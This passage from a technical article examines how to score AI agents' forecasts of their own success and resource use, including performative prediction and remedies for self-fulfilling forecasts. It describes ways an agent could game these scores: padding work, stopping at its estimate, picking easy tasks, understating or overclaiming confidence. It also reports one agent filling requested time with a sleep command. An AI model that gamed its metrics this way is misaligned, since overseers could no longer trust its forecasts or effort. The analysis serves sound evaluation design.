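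The log scale is better for comparing forecasters across tasks of very different sizes, because it measures how many times too high or too low their predictions are. Measuring error in tokens or dollars is better for judging a budget, because the manager pays the full cost of a large miss. An average on the log scale is also a poor basis for a budget, because for lognormal costs it converts back to the median, which is lower than the mean.

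### Stopping a run

A measure for stopping decisions has to distinguish an agent's ability to predict failure from the effect of run length. In ALFWorld, successful runs end early and failed runs continue, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested a baseline that uses only the step number and scores earlier steps higher. Over whole runs, the baseline's AUROC matched or beat that of every trained agent's stated confidence. In the first three steps, it fell to 0.50, which is chance level. A fair test therefore compares estimates made at the same step of different runs.

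*BAGEN* used F1 scores to measure how well agents recognise runs that will fail. For predictions of failure, F1 combines the share that are correct with the share of actual failures they catch. Lin and colleagues calculated F1 for "impossible" and for "feasible" and averaged the two. On Search-R1, GPT-5.2 Instant's average was 40% at the first turn. Always answering "feasible" would also have scored about 40%, because the model succeeded on 68% of these tasks. Over all turns, its F1 for recognising failure was zero.

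F1 also doesn't measure how much an alarm saves, since an alarm on the last turn counts as much as one on the second. It is more useful to apply the stopping rule to recorded runs, as Lin and colleagues also did, and estimate the value of what it would have saved and lost. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each, half of them fail, and a rule saves 60% of the money spent on failures but ends four runs that would have succeeded. The rule saves $60, so it is worth using if each success is worth less than $15.

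### When the agent can make its forecast come true

An agent can influence the results it predicts, unlike a weather forecaster. If it predicts that a task will take a million tokens, it can make the prediction come true by stopping there with the work unfinished, or by rechecking finished work until it has used them. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it filled a requested working time with a sleep command. An agent that chooses its tasks can also improve its score by picking ones it is sure of. If it succeeds on 95% of them and always states 95%, its Brier score is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an agent that is equally well calibrated on tasks it solves half the time.

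Forecasts can also change the outcome by influencing the people who read them, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run may lead readers to withdraw their money. Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of that assumption to 1956.

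In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that can affect the outcome they predict. They write $f(p)$ for the probability of the event once the forecaster has stated $p$. A forecast is honest if it is still accurate once stated, that is, if $f(p) = p$, and they call such a forecast a fixed point.

Suppose a user gives more time and help to tasks that the agent sounds confident about, so that when the agent forecasts success with probability $p$, its actual chance of success is $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$. The only honest forecast is 40%, because only there does the forecast equal the chance of success. The expected Brier score is $0.2 + 0.1p$, which is 0.24 for the honest forecast but lowest at $p = 0$. An agent trained to minimise its Brier score would therefore state 0%, even though the Brier score is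 proper. The user would then give up on the task, and the agent would succeed 20% of the time instead of 40%. Its score would improve to 0.20 because its failure would be more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove several general results about this:

- For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.
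- For events with two outcomes, such as success and failure, some scoring rules keep the error as small as the designer likes, provided she can put a limit on the forecast's influence.
- With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. The error that remains grows at least in proportion to the influence, when the influence is small.

The positive result for two outcomes is hard to use. With an influence of 0.5, as in the example, their rule keeps the error below 0.01 by making accuracy about 360 times as important near a probability of two thirds as near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee makes accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Forecasts of tokens or minutes have many possible outcomes, so no such rule is available for them.

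These theorems describe a forecaster that knows its own influence and maximises its expected score. They don't show that current agents manipulate their results when someone only asks for an estimate. The danger is greater when a developer uses the score as a training reward, since training may produce this manipulation without anyone intending it.

### Remedies for self-fulfilling forecasts

*BAGEN* replays recorded runs, which removes the forecast's influence on the run. The agent makes its forecast after the run is over, so the forecast cannot change the resources the run used, and a proper scoring rule works as intended. However, replay measures only forecasts of runs in which the agent had no budget and made no promises. An agent may work differently if it knows its estimate will become its limit, and only a live test can show whether it does.

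Another remedy is to separate the predictor from the actor, as Kaddour and colleagues did with their assessors. This works if the acting agent never sees the estimate and nobody changes the run because of it. The developer should also leave the acting model unchanged while training the predictor. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own records, the models' behaviour changed, so the same model can't safely fill both roles unless the developer measures its behaviour again after training.

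In everyday use, separation fails because a supervisor acts on the estimates. She never learns how the runs she stopped would have ended, and her reviews change the results she rejects. She can avoid this bias by letting a small random share of runs finish regardless of the estimate and scoring the forecasts on those. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and describes a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

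A third remedy is to reward success and accuracy together, as Damani and colleagues do. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, so an agent that controls only its own effort gains nothing by failing on purpose. The remedy is weaker when the forecast influences other people. In the example of the helpful user, the expected reward is $0.4p$, so the agent does best by overclaiming. Stating 100% raises its success rate to 70% but makes its forecast 30 points too high.

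When an agent predicts its own token use, the joint reward also has to penalize the tokens themselves. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point per token, plus the interval score multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If the work would finish below the predicted range, wasting one more token loses 1 point but reduces the weighted interval score by $2\lambda/\alpha$. For an 80% range ($\alpha = 0.2$), padding therefore raises the reward whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.1. A developer who cares a great deal about accurate forecasts could easily set $\lambda$ higher than that and so reward the agent for wasting tokens.

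The safest way to measure an agent is to use replay, then run a smaller live test to see whether the agent works differently when its forecasts count. For training, a separate predictor is safer than a joint reward because the predictor can't influence the outcomes it is scored on. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly show that repeatedly fitting forecasts to the outcomes that earlier forecasts produced leads to honest fixed points under suitable conditions, because the forecaster treats those outcomes as given. Neither replay nor a separate predictor stops an agent from choosing easy tasks, so the tester should assign the tasks and count the ones the agent declines.

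| Use | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a result | Cost of the resulting decisions at the stated threshold, or the Brier score over a plausible range of thresholds | Requires a figure for the cost of an error, and is noisy when costly errors are rare |
| Rank results from different tasks for review | Failures found with the reviews available, or between-task AUROC if capacity varies | Ignores whether the probabilities are too high, which matters when several agents share reviewers |
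| Choose among attempts at one task | Within-task AUROC | Requires many tasks with both successes and failures |
| Set a budget | Interval score, in logs to compare forecasters and in dollars to judge the budget | The agent can improve it by padding its work or stopping at its estimate |
| Stop a run | Money saved minus the value of lost successes when the rule is applied to recorded runs | Recorded runs can't show how the agent works when it knows it may be stopped |
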